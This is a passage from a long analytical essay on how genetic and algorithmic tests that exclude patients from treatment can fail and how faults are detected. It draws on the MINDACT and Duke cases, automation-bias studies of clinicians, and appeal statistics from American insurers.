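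A few jurors did think about those people. One worried that the data would favour patients who were already relatively well. Van der Veer and colleagues explain that people have to be fit enough to receive a donated kidney, so little is known about how sicker patients would do, although some might benefit. The old rule for cystic fibrosis drugs caused the same problem, because excluding patients with rare variants kept data on them scarce.

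Several differences between the scenarios could explain why the jurors voted differently on medical and non-medical decisions. People may want reasons mainly when they lose, and an applicant who doesn't get the job is much easier to picture than a patient who doesn't get the kidney. Jurors also doubted that there was a single best person for a job, and they thought that data on hiring and crime were more likely to be biased. The witnesses were different too. In the healthcare scenarios the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, while in the others they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts who would use the systems.

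The survey of heart patients cannot isolate reactions to refusal either. Patients who say that AI should not decide "whether to implant" a defibrillator are objecting to AI approving the device as well as refusing it. The device carries risks, some patients live in fear of its shocks, and Lindinger and colleagues cite research in which a minority of patients later regretted having it. A participant who gave AI the lowest score may have been imagining that it would force the device on them.

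People with more at stake may be warier of medical AI. In the COMFORT survey, 29.2% of the 199 patients in poor health had rather negative views of AI in medicine, compared with 5.3% of those in very good health. The sickest patients are the most likely to be running out of treatments, so they may have more reason to fear a refusal. But they may also be older or have had worse experiences of healthcare, and Busch and colleagues did not ask them about refusals.

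None of these surveys and experiments randomly varied whether treatment was offered or refused, and none concerned refusing treatment on genetic grounds. The evidence on how patients react to a refusal therefore comes mainly from interviews, such as those with the leukaemia patients and the adults with cystic fibrosis. These interviews involved few people and often concerned a hypothetical algorithm.

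An experiment could separate the three complaints by assigning people to read one of eight short stories. In each, either a doctor or a model would decide, with or without a reason, to offer a drug or refuse it. The explanations predict different results:

- If people reject the machine, they should rate the model below the doctor by about the same amount whether it offers the drug or refuses it.
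- If they mind the missing reason, supplying one should raise their ratings, whoever makes the decision.
- If they mind the refusal, they should accept an offer from either source and resent a refusal from either.

The three complaints may also make one another worse. People might tolerate a model that offers them a drug without explanation, and tolerate a doctor who refuses it, but find an unexplained refusal by a model worse than the sum of the separate effects. That result would support many patients' specific complaint about being refused treatment on an algorithm's output alone.

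Researchers could test whether genetics itself affects people's reactions by basing the same decision on a genetic test for some participants and on a brain scan for others. Most of the Dutch respondents accepted the pharmacogenetic passport, so genetic information alone does not seem to put most people off, but that passport did not decide whether they could have a drug. The stories should also vary whether another treatment is available. A carrier of HLA-B\*57:01 who cannot take abacavir can usually take a different HIV drug, and may see the test as protection. Someone with no other option might see the same kind of result as a refusal of treatment, however well it is explained and whoever delivers it.

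## How genetics-based decision systems fail, and who can notice

Some patients distrust genetic predictions because they expect the equipment or software behind them to fail. A few documented failures have changed people's treatment, but it is unclear whether patients could have caught them, because a refusal of treatment caused by a fault looks like any other refusal.

In the hypothetical clinic, the working test recognises 90% of the 400 patients who would respond to the drug. Suppose a fault cuts that to 70% and nothing else changes:

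| | Working test | Faulty test |
|---|---|---|
| Responders offered the drug | 360 | 280 |
| Responders excluded | 40 | 120 |
| Non-responders offered the drug | 120 | 120 |
| Non-responders excluded | 480 | 480 |
| Share of exclusions that are wrong | 7.7% | 20% |

An excluded patient's chance of having lost a drug that would have worked rises from 1 in 13 to 1 in 5.

The clinic has a better chance of noticing than any patient, because it sees everyone's results. It normally excludes 52% of patients and now excludes 60%. If the true share is $p$, the share in a group of $n$ patients will usually fall within

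$$p \pm 2\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 100 patients, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so a figure of 60% could easily be due to chance. For 1,000 patients it is about 3 points, so 60% should stand out. Tracking treated patients' outcomes is slower and less reliable. The clinic has to wait for the drug to work before it can count responses, and the response rate falls from 75% to 70%, which is only just outside the normal range for 400 people.

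### Eight months of shifted results

A fault of this kind affected MINDACT, a trial of the 70-gene test, which uses gene activity in a breast tumour to predict whether the cancer is likely to spread. *70-Gene signature as an aid to treatment decisions in early-stage breast cancer* (Cardoso, van't Veer and Bogaerts, 2016) reports the results of the trial, which enrolled 6,693 patients to find out whether the test could safely spare some of them chemotherapy. Each patient got one risk class from the test and another from clinical features such as tumour size. Under the trial's rules, patients classed as low risk on both were not supposed to have chemotherapy, and patients classed as high risk on both were. If the two results conflicted, the one to follow was chosen at random.

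The test measures gene activity through RNA, which technicians extract from the tumour with a chemical solution. That solution changed, and from 24 May 2009 to 30 January 2010 the readings shifted enough to put some patients in the wrong class. *Controlling technical variation amongst 6693 patient microarrays of the randomized MINDACT trial* (Jacob, Witteveen and colleagues, 2020) reports that the manufacturer had not announced the change. The laboratory fixed the problem with a new reference RNA, a standard sample that it processes alongside every tumour for comparison.

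The trial team later corrected the genomic risk class of 177 patients. The supplement to the trial report attributes 153 of these corrections to the solution, while the main article gives 162. In 170 of the 177 cases, the original result had been too high. Under the trial's rules, 37 of the 177 patients had received the wrong treatment. Of these, 35 should not have had chemotherapy, and two should have had it but did not. The errors therefore mostly led to overtreatment, the opposite of a false exclusion. If the new solution had lowered scores instead of raising them, patients who needed chemotherapy would have missed it.

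Thirty-seven patients is about 1 in 180, a small number compared with the errors that even a working test makes. But the solution's effect was concentrated in eight months. If patients enrolled at a steady rate, the laboratory tested about 1,000 of them in those months and put roughly 15% in the wrong class. On the same assumption, the share of high-risk results would have jumped from about 36% to about 51%. Anyone tracking that share could have noticed the jump within two months, though some of the eight months may have been spent tracing the cause.

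Jacob and colleagues mention that the laboratory also ran control samples with known scores in every batch. Controls can reveal a shift quickly, but only in the steps they go through. For example, a control made from already extracted RNA would not reveal a shift caused by a new extraction solution.

If a patient had doubted her result in the autumn of 2009 and asked for a repeat test, the laboratory would probably have made the same mistake, because it was still using the same solution. A repeat test a few months later would probably have given her the right answer.

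Some clinical risk assessments were wrong too. After cancer centres sent updated details on tumour size, grade, lymph nodes and other features, the trial team corrected the clinical risk class of 103 patients, 21 of whom had received the wrong treatment. Relying on clinical assessment instead of the genetic test would not have prevented this kind of error.

The 177 corrections also included five sample swaps. That count covers only swaps that changed a patient's class, so there may have been others between patients with the same result. Years later, Jacob and colleagues looked for pairs of tumours with suspiciously similar gene activity. Of the 15 samples they reprocessed, two were mix-ups and 13 were genuine. A patient who suspects a swap can ask for another test, but for a tumour test this may depend on whether the hospital kept some of the tissue.

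### Reversed labels at Duke

The 70-gene test worked before and after the shift, but a set of tests that Duke University used to choose chemotherapy may never have worked.

In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues described a way to predict which cancer drugs would work for a patient. They took laboratory-grown cancer cells, picked those most and least sensitive to a drug, and looked for the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups. A model then used those genes to classify a patient's tumour. The Institute of Medicine's expert inquiry report, *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), lists three trials in which Duke used such predictions to choose between standard drugs for breast or lung cancer. The trials had enrolled 127 patients by July 2010.

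Researchers at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas wanted to use the method and asked two statisticians there, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, to check it. The statisticians could not reproduce the results. *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) explains how they worked backwards from the published data to find out what the Duke team had done.

For the drug doxorubicin, the Duke team classed 23 of 122 patient samples as sensitive and 99 as resistant. In the leukaemia data they said they had used, 94 patients were sensitive to a closely related drug and 28 were resistant. The cells used to build the model also had reversed labels, and the sensitive group included a cell line named for its resistance to doxorubicin. With the labels reversed, an otherwise accurate test would recommend doxorubicin to patients who would not benefit. Some patient samples appeared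 more than once, including one that was labelled sensitive once and resistant three times.

The published list of genes for cisplatin was off by one row, so it named the genes in the rows next to the ones the software had chosen. After Baggerly and Coombes corrected for this, 41 of the 45 entries matched. The other four were genes that the Duke team had singled out as biologically interesting, including ERCC1 and ERCC4, which help cells repair DNA. Two of the four were not on the chips that supplied the data.

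This case is a problem for both sides of the argument about explanations. A patient who asked why the test favoured a particular drug could have heard a persuasive account of DNA repair that had nothing to do with how the model worked. If the patient had asked for proof of accuracy instead, the published results would have been misleading too. For one drug, the published predictions scored 0.943 on a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking of patients and 0.5 is no better than chance. Baggerly and Coombes rebuilt the predictions as closely as they could and got 0.348. Durán and Jongsma would have patients trust a process with a good track record, but this test's published record was unreliable.

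The trials did not end for good until four years after the statisticians first asked questions. Baggerly and Coombes began writing to the Duke team in November 2006 and published their concerns in 2007. Potti and Nevins replied that their approach was "reproducible and robust". According to the Institute of Medicine, university leaders saw the dispute as a technical disagreement. In September 2009 the National Cancer Institute, the US government's cancer research agency, was reviewing a proposal for another trial when it learned that Duke was already using the tests to treat patients.

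Duke suspended the trials in October and asked two outside statisticians to review them. During the review, Baggerly found that all the samples in some newly posted validation data were mislabeled, and he told the university. Its leaders feared biasing the review, so they did not tell the statisticians. The reviewers concluded that the approach was viable, and the trials restarted in February 2010.

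In July 2010, according to the Institute of Medicine, more than 30 statisticians and bioinformatics scientists wrote to the National Cancer Institute's director about the tests, and Duke suspended the trials again. William Barry, who had worked with the Duke team, then found the original measurements behind the cisplatin test. The test's predictions had matched the incorrect measurements well, but the association disappeared when he used the correct ones. Duke ended two of the trials in November 2010 and the third in February 2011. Salter, Acharya and colleagues withdrew a related paper in *Retraction* (2011), citing errors in how the earlier validation data recorded patients' responses.

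The trials used the predictions to choose among standard drugs, so a wrong prediction did not leave any patient without chemotherapy, but it could have put them on the less suitable drug. No patient could have discovered the problem from their own result. A second sample would have gone through the same model, and the patient's doctor had the same published papers as everyone else. Even people close to the work missed the problem or kept quiet. Duke later surveyed 162 investigators who had worked on 40 of Potti's papers, and none had made inquiries or called for a retraction before the university contacted them.

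Baggerly and Coombes succeeded because much of the data and some of the software were public, and they were willing to spend a lot of time on the problem. *Reproducible Data Analysis With R in Laboratory Hematology* attributes the problem partly to spreadsheets, where clicking and copying leave no record to review.

### A variant that might have meant more

A laboratory can also read a gene correctly but misjudge what it means. One mother accused a laboratory of doing this to her son.

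Christian Millare suffered from seizures and died in January 2008, aged two. The year before, Athena Diagnostics had tested his SCN1A gene and reported a variant of uncertain significance. Harmful variants in this gene can cause Dravet syndrome, a severe form of epilepsy. Common seizure drugs that block sodium channels can make the syndrome worse, and Christian was taking increasing doses of them.

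His mother, Amy Williams, sued Athena and its parent company, Quest Diagnostics, in February 2016, according to *Belser v. Quest Diagnostics, Inc* (US District Court for the District of South Carolina, 2020). She alleged that Athena had not followed its own criteria for classifying variants and should have confirmed that Christian had Dravet syndrome.

The companies disputed this, and their lawyers pointed out that the 2007 report called Dravet syndrome "possible" and strongly recommended testing both parents (BuzzFeed News, *This Woman Says Her 2-Year-Old Died Because Of A False DNA Test*). Williams said she had not seen the report at the time. Her lawyers said she did not know until 2014 that Athena had done the test (GenomeWeb, *Plaintiffs Argue Against Quest, Athena's Motion To Dismiss Negligence Case*, 2016).

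The companies also argued that she had sued too late, because a six-year limit on medical malpractice claims applied. This raised the question of whether a genetic testing laboratory was a health care provider under state law. In *Williams v. Quest*, the South Carolina Supreme Court held that a laboratory was one when it tested for an existing disease at the request of the patient's doctor. The DNA Exchange's *What A Mess* (2020) reports that the federal court eventually granted summary judgment to the companies. The judge therefore decided the case without a trial, and no jury heard Williams's allegations.

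If Williams's account is right, she could not have contested the result while her son was alive, because she had neither the report nor the laboratory's name. Repeating the test would not have helped, since it would have found the same variant. Testing the parents might have helped, because a variant that neither parent carries is more likely to explain a severe disease in their child.

A classification that later changes was not necessarily a mistake when the laboratory made it, because the decisive evidence sometimes appears only when somebody falls ill. The law firm GRSM describes defending a laboratory in a lawsuit over a variant in the gene ABCD1. The laboratory reclassified the variant as likely to cause disease after a child who had it tested positive for X-ALD, a rare inherited disorder, and that result was the critical evidence for the change. The trial court dismissed all the claims,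 and the plaintiffs appealed. This account comes from the winning side.

How a genetic variant is classified also depends on who classifies it. Cannizzo, Newett and colleagues (2026), in *The relationship between uncertainty and trust in genomic medicine and research*, summarise Hedgecoe's observations of meetings at a British genomics service, where the staff's trust in other centres influenced whether they classed an uncertain variant as harmful or harmless. An opinion from another laboratory could therefore change a classification that repeating the test would only confirm.

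### Blind spots

Some errors happen even when the equipment works and staff do their jobs correctly, because the system's designers had too little data on some groups of people or because the test does not look for variants that those groups carry.

Manrai and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities*, studied variants linked to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle. Several patients, all of African or unspecified ancestry, had received reports of disease-causing variants that laboratories later reclassified as benign. The misclassified variants were more common among Black Americans than white Americans. A variant that many healthy people carry is unlikely to cause a rare disease, but earlier comparison groups had included too few Black people to make it obvious how common these variants were.

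A small calculation shows how much a few more people can help. Suppose 2% of Black people and almost no white people carry a harmless variant. The chance that a comparison group with $n$ Black participants contains no carrier is

$$0.98^n$$

If there are no Black participants, the laboratory will almost certainly miss that healthy people carry the variant. With 100 Black participants, the chance of missing it falls to 13%, and with 200 it falls to under 2%. Simulations by Manrai and colleagues also suggested that including even a small number of Black Americans would probably have prevented the misclassifications.

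A test panel can have a similar gap. European laboratories commonly test for four variants of the DPYD gene before fluoropyrimidine chemotherapy. These were chosen largely from research on people of European descent, and they don't include c.557A>G, a harmful variant found mainly in people of African descent. A carrier of that variant can get a normal result and then receive a dangerous dose.

Patients can ask which variants the laboratory looked for and whether a broader test exists. But people usually find a gap in the reference data only by comparing groups of patients, as the cystic fibrosis registry did.

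### When a challenge can expose a fault

An individual challenge works best when checking the decision changes whatever went wrong the first time:

| Fault | Would repeating the test help? | Who is best placed to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped sample | Yes, with a new or correctly labelled sample | A patient or doctor who finds the result odd; the laboratory, through identity checks |
| Shifted measurements | Only after a repair, or at a laboratory without the fault | The laboratory, by tracking controls and the share of patients in each class |
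| Wrong labels in the data behind a model | No | Independent statisticians with the data and code |
| Misread variant | No, though testing relatives or a new interpretation might | Another laboratory, or a specialist who knows the patient's symptoms |
| Blind spot | Only with a broader test or better reference data | Researchers or patient organisations that compare groups |

Even a successful challenge may correct only part of the problem. If two patients' tubes were swapped and one patient's result is corrected, the other patient still has the wrong one. The hospital has to look for that patient, who may have been pleased with the result and had no reason to question it.

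Challenges can also reveal a wider fault if somebody keeps track of them. Suppose 30 of the 600 patients whom the faulty test excludes ask for a repeat, and the clinic sends their samples to an unaffected laboratory. The fault caused 80 of the 600 exclusions, so about four of the 30 results should change. If the test worked and measured genes consistently, almost none would. Four reversals should be enough to make the clinic stop and investigate. If different doctors handle the four cases and nobody compares them, the other 76 patients will never learn that the fault caused their exclusion.

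### Finding everyone else affected

A single software fault can affect many patients at once, as happened with QRISK2, a risk calculator that does not use genetics. English GPs used it to estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke from facts such as age, blood pressure and smoking, and to help decide whether to offer a statin. In May 2016 the British medicines regulator announced that a fault in one of the main GP record systems had caused some wrong scores. Some patients might have taken statins unnecessarily, while others who needed them might have gone without. GPs had to contact the patients who needed further action.

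QRISK2 also had a public online version, so a sceptical patient could have entered their own details and compared the scores. Patients can rarely do this with a genetic model, because they would need both the model and their own laboratory readings.

Genetic laboratories do not always reanalyze old results. *Genomics workforce views on automating genomic reanalysis* (King, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) describes reanalysis in Australia as ad hoc, because either the patient has to get a new referral or a clinician has to prompt the laboratory. The paper cites an estimate that 17,000 Australians tested between 2018 and 2021 would benefit from reanalysis. These patients are still looking for a diagnosis, but a patient refused a drug because of a genetic variant has the same problem if that variant is later reinterpreted.

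Software could recheck all these results automatically. King and colleagues discussed the idea in focus groups with 21 genomics staff in August 2022. The staff generally supported it but wanted a person to check each result before a patient heard it. Some worried about false positives. One pointed out that a laboratory using different software might get a different answer from the original, which would make it hard to tell a correction from a new error.

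Staff differed on how well they needed to understand the software. One clinical scientist would question the process only if a lot of "really weird and unfortunate variants" kept appearing. Waiting for odd results might catch software that flags too many variants, but it would miss software that overlooks harmful ones, because nothing in the results would look strange.

A laboratory that finds a mistake still has to reach the patient, who may have moved or may not take in the correction. Cannizzo and colleagues describe Halverson's 2020 interviews with people whose results for hereditary cancer risk had changed. Most were not distressed, and only a minority lost trust in medical genetics. All of them had been recontacted, but their recall of the new interpretation was limited. A corrected report may therefore not be enough for a patient wrongly refused a drug. The clinic would also have to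 explain, while the drug could still help, that it is now an option.

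## Whether human review and appeals correct mistakes

Until a clinic finds and fixes a fault in its test, each excluded patient depends on someone questioning their result. A clinician might do so before the decision takes effect. According to *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review the outputs of medical AI. If the clinician accepts a wrong result, the patient may still be able to appeal.

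### What a reviewer needs

Having a doctor present when the result arrives is not enough to correct mistakes. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary in which Davy van de Sande and two colleagues list four conditions for meaningful oversight: the reviewer must know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it, and be able in practice to intervene. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that hospitals should also decide in advance who reviews a decision, when, with what information, and how they record it.

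A reviewer of a genetic exclusion also needs the underlying data and some independence from the first decision. A reviewer who sees only "two copies of APOE4" can confirm that the clinic applied the lecanemab rule correctly, but cannot spot a swapped sample. A reviewer who knows the first decision may look for reasons to agree with it.

If a doctor in the hypothetical clinic spent 15 minutes reviewing each of the 520 exclusions, the reviews would take 130 hours, or about three and a half working weeks. At one minute each, they would take less than nine hours, but a minute is only long enough to read the result and sign.

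Authority can be missing even when everything else is in place, as it is for a European memory-clinic doctor bound by the lecanemab label.

People who work in genetics want a computer's results checked both by a person and against another method. Hallowell, Badger and colleagues (2022), in *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, interviewed 20 people, mainly clinical geneticists and data scientists, about software that suggests a rare disease from a photograph of the patient's face. Most saw the software as an aid to the doctor's judgement. Several said that a molecular test could confirm or refute its suggestion, and one said that laboratories usually run a new technology alongside the old one until people trust it.

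A patient excluded by a genetic test doesn't have that backup, because the test itself is in doubt. Reviewers need another check, such as a new sample, another laboratory or, for some drugs, an experiment on the patient's own cells or a trial period on the drug.

Human reviewers may also lack the knowledge to catch the software's mistakes. One specialist interviewed said the face-reading software was not yet good enough, and that only long experience made this obvious. In 10 or 15 years, when such specialists have retired, a doctor who trusted the software blindly might make the wrong diagnosis. Most interviewees belonged to a consortium that develops or supports these tools, which makes their insistence on human oversight more striking.

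King and colleagues interviewed Australian genomics staff about automated reanalysis. Some wanted to be able to review the decisions the software made along the way, in addition to a final human check. Staff also warned that the laboratory would need up-to-date information about the patient's symptoms, and that the genetic pathologists who might do the checking were "extremely rare and in high demand".

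Which cases people review matters as much as who reviews them. In the proposed Australian system, laboratory staff would assess only the variants that the software flagged, so they could reject a false alarm but would not find a harmful variant the software had missed. Similarly, if a clinic's doctors review only the patients recommended for treatment on the basis of a test, they will not find patients who were wrongly excluded unless someone also reviews the exclusions.

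### What clinicians do with wrong advice

Experiments on automation bias test how often clinicians accept a machine's wrong advice, which gives some idea of how many errors a reviewer would catch. None of the experiments below involved a genetic exclusion.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

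More recent experiments also find that wrong advice does harm, though the size of the effect varies a lot. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, incorrect feedback lowered participants' accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points. At those rates, the feedback would improve accuracy on balance unless it was wrong at least about three-quarters of the time. A hospital could therefore have good reason to use an AI system even if it can't rely on its staff to catch the system's errors.

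In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) tested 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from an AI system, and accepted or rejected the advice. The advice was wrong in 11 cases. Participants learned after every case whether they had been right, so they had plenty of warning that the system was unreliable. They still accepted half of the incorrect recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16.5% of the correct ones (112 of 680).

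Participants rated the incorrect advice as less trustworthy, by about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale, but often accepted it despite their doubts. Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing decisions as rejections, so they may have understated how often people accepted bad advice. But this was a pilot study of people from a paid online panel, nobody independently verified their licences, and half of them had only 45 seconds per case. Doctors treating real patients might be more careful or more rushed.

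It is possible to work out what reviewers with this record would do in the hypothetical clinic, where the test wrongly excludes 40 patients and correctly excludes 480:

| | Wrong exclusions | Correct exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 40 | 480 |
| Share the reviewers overturn | 50% | 16.5% |
| Patients who get the drug after review | 20 | 79 |

Twenty patients would gain a treatment that works, and 79 would take a drug that does nothing for them. About 20% of the overturned exclusions would have been mistakes, compared with 7.7% of all exclusions, so this review is much better than overriding results at random. Its value depends on the drug's side effects and how much the 20 patients gain.

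Real reviewers would probably be worse at catching an ordinary false exclusion, in which the system denies a patient a treatment that would have worked. The fictional cases contained the clues needed to spot a bad recommendation, but a real patient who would have responded to treatment may have exactly the same record as one who would not.

Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. In a trial summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT. About 70% did. Those who received advice containing deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free advice.

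Warnings about the reliability of AI advice can improve physicians' diagnoses. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT's advice on six cases, with deliberate errors in the advice for three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other language models. Their diagnostic scores were on average 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group's, though the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

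A traffic light of that kind would catch some bad reasoning, but probably not a swapped sample, because all three models would receive the same wrong genotype.

### Review as an excuse

Ben Green argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that requiring human review can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on how people should supervise algorithms used by governments. According to Green, most research shows that people cannot reliably supervise algorithms as these policies require. He argues that the requirement therefore gives everyone a false sense of security, and agencies adopt algorithms they might otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, agencies and vendors can blame the employee responsible for oversight.

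His examples come mainly from courts, policing and welfare offices, but several writers have made similar complaints about medicine. *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) excerpts a June 2026 Lancet article of the same title, in which Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that human review of medical AI is often just cursory approval because clinicians are short of time, inclined to defer to the output, and constrained by their institutions. They also think a single reviewer is badly placed to notice harms that fall on particular groups, as happened to patients with rare cystic fibrosis variants. They would give communities the power to suspend harmful systems and make institutions, rather than individual clinicians, liable for them. The legal scholar Nicholson Price also thinks oversight of medical AI relies too heavily on individual clinicians, according to *Improving Regulatory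 Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026).

Toro-Tobon gives the example of an endocrinologist who judges a lump in a patient's thyroid to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor follows the tool, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document and justify the decision, and may be liable if the tool turns out to be right.

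A doctor who prescribes a drug that a genetic test has ruled out takes a risk. If the patient then has a serious reaction, the doctor will be on record as having gone against the test result, whereas nobody is likely to find out if the doctor withholds the drug because of a false result. This pushes doctors towards accepting these results, although some cancer doctors tend to override them, and a doctor can do either without checking whether the result is correct.

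Green would keep human oversight of algorithms, but before using one, an agency would have to justify in writing why it should use it at all, with evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and then get public approval. A hospital could produce such evidence by mixing some results known to be wrong into the cases its doctors review and counting how many the doctors catch. It would stop these results before they reached any patient.

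He argues convincingly that a signature is not proof of safety, but his argument shows less about what review can achieve when hospitals organise it properly. The nurses and physicians rejected half of the bad advice, and reviewers with more time, better data and a second sample might reject more.

### What makes patients trust a review

In an international survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3% of patients thought an endoscopist needed to oversee the AI. But a review can reassure patients or correct mistakes without doing both.

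Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 American adults in 2024 to imagine having a scan for lung cancer. Some got a recommendation from a radiologist alone. Others learned that an AI system had agreed with the radiologist, had wanted more testing, or had wanted less. They then rated how far they agreed with the radiologist on a scale from 1 to 6:

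| | Average agreement with the radiologist | Share who chose the test the radiologist recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 4.57 | 63.0% |
| Radiologist and AI agree | 4.55 | 63.3% |
| Radiologist wants more testing than AI | 4.63 | 64.5% |
| Radiologist wants less testing than AI | 4.01 | 47.9% |

On average, participants did not agree more with a radiologist who confirmed the AI's finding. When the radiologist overruled the AI, they agreed less only if the radiologist recommended doing less. They had no information about whether the radiologist or the AI was more accurate, so they were reacting to the direction of the disagreement. People who generally prefer to avoid medical intervention disagreed more with the radiologist who wanted extra tests, while those who prefer to have everything possible done agreed more.

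The pattern may not carry over from extra testing to a drug with serious side effects, and most participants were not patients awaiting a real result. If it does, a patient would welcome a doctor who overruled an exclusion and get little comfort from one who carefully confirmed it. Madanay and colleagues worry that doctors will go along with an AI system that recommends more care, to avoid upsetting patients. A hospital that judged its reviewers by patient satisfaction could encourage the same thing.

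In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) examined the separate effects of explanations, human oversight and the chance to contest a decision. Their 267 participants considered an algorithm's decision on a loan application. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer. They found no evidence that human oversight affected either perception.

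Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022), in *What's the Appeal?*, asked people what kind of review they would want after an algorithm made a decision that significantly affected them. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part, and a quick result. A reviewer who listens to an objection offers more than one who supervises in the background, so this preference need not contradict the loan study. Participants also saw a review as fairer if it was more likely to go their way, so perceived fairness is a poor guide to whether a review reaches the right answer.

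Together, the two studies suggest that patients would value an appeal where they could speak to someone more than a line in a letter saying a doctor had checked the result. Neither study tested whether such an appeal corrects more mistakes.

### Appeals against American insurers

Nobody seems to have counted appeals by patients excluded from a treatment because of their genes. The best-documented healthcare appeals are against American insurers' refusals to pay, which are mostly about whether a treatment is necessary and have little to do with genes.

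Medicare Advantage plans, which are private insurance plans that the US government funds for older and disabled people, often require doctors to get approval before treatment. In 2023 the plans fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests, or 6.4% of the total, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.7% of those denials. The insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the denials they reconsidered.

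It is tempting to conclude that about four in five denials were wrong. But people choose which denials to appeal, and they presumably pick the ones they expect to win. The figures divide all denials as follows:

- Insurers reversed about 9.6% on appeal (11.7% × 81.7%).
- They upheld about 2.1%.
- Nobody appealed the other 88.3%, so nobody knows how many of them would have survived.

The share of all denials that an appeal would have reversed could therefore be anywhere from about 10% to 98%. The success rate of appeals can be a misleading guide to how many decisions were wrong. In the hypothetical clinic, suppose four of the 40 wrongly excluded patients appeal, along with one of the 480 correctly excluded patients, and the reviewers get every case right. Four of the five appeals succeed, a rate of 80%, although only 7.7% of the exclusions were wrong.

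A reversal also doesn't always mean that the original denial was a mistake. An insurer may rightly deny a claim because a document is missing, then approve it once the doctor sends the document. The insurer also decides the first appeal, and it may uphold a bad denial or approve the claim because arguing costs more than paying.

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, relies on a similar statistic. The families of two patients who had died sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut short payment for nursing care after a hospital stay. They put its error rate at 90%, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and said that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth replied that the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several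 claims but allowed those for breach of contract to proceed.

If the plaintiffs' figures are right, appeals could not have protected most patients, whatever the algorithm's real error rate was. The 90% figure is very weak evidence about the patients who never appealed. To estimate the error rate, independent clinicians would have to review a random sample of all denials, including uncontested ones.

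The US government has since brought technology companies into traditional Medicare, which previously required advance approval for few services. A pilot called WISeR began in six states in January 2026. It covers services that officials consider prone to waste, including skin substitutes and some knee surgery, and the companies can use AI to review requests. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse, but the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves, so the clinician works for a business that gains from refusals. That is a poor arrangement for independent review, even if the clinician has enough time and full authority to approve requests.

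### Three patients out of 40

Suppose patients in the hypothetical clinic appealed about as often as American insurance patients, and with about as much success. If 10% of the 40 wrongly excluded patients appeal and 80% of those succeed, the number who get the drug is

$$40 \times 0.10 \times 0.80 = 3.2$$

About three patients are restored to treatment, and 37 are not. Changing the two percentages shows which matters more:

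| Share who appeal | Share of those who succeed | Restored | Still wrongly excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 3.2 | 36.8 |
| 10% | 100% | 4 | 36 |
| 50% | 80% | 16 | 24 |
| 100% | 80% | 32 | 8 |

Getting half of these patients to appeal would help about 13 more patients, while making the reviewers perfect would help less than one more. A clinic that wants appeals to correct its mistakes should therefore start by telling patients when it has excluded them, explaining why and how to object, and giving them someone who can help.

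The 80% success rate is a generous estimate for appeals of treatment decisions based on genetics. Patients appealing an insurance denial can often win with a better letter from their doctor. When a genetic test works properly but wrongly excludes a patient from treatment, the patient usually has no new document to send, so a success rate that high is more plausible when the test has malfunctioned.

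Correctly excluded patients will appeal too. If 10% of the 480 do, the clinic will have another 48 appeals to hear. If reviewers mistakenly grant a fifth of those, about ten people will take a drug that won't help them, three times the number of wrongly excluded patients who get the drug by appealing. Requiring stronger evidence would reduce the number of mistaken approvals, but reviewers would also reject some valid appeals.

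### A fault that took a lawsuit to find

An appeal can achieve more when it leads somebody to examine the whole system. This happened in Arkansas, where the state used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. The case did not involve genetics, but the algorithm sorted people into classes based on facts in their records, much as a genetic exclusion does.

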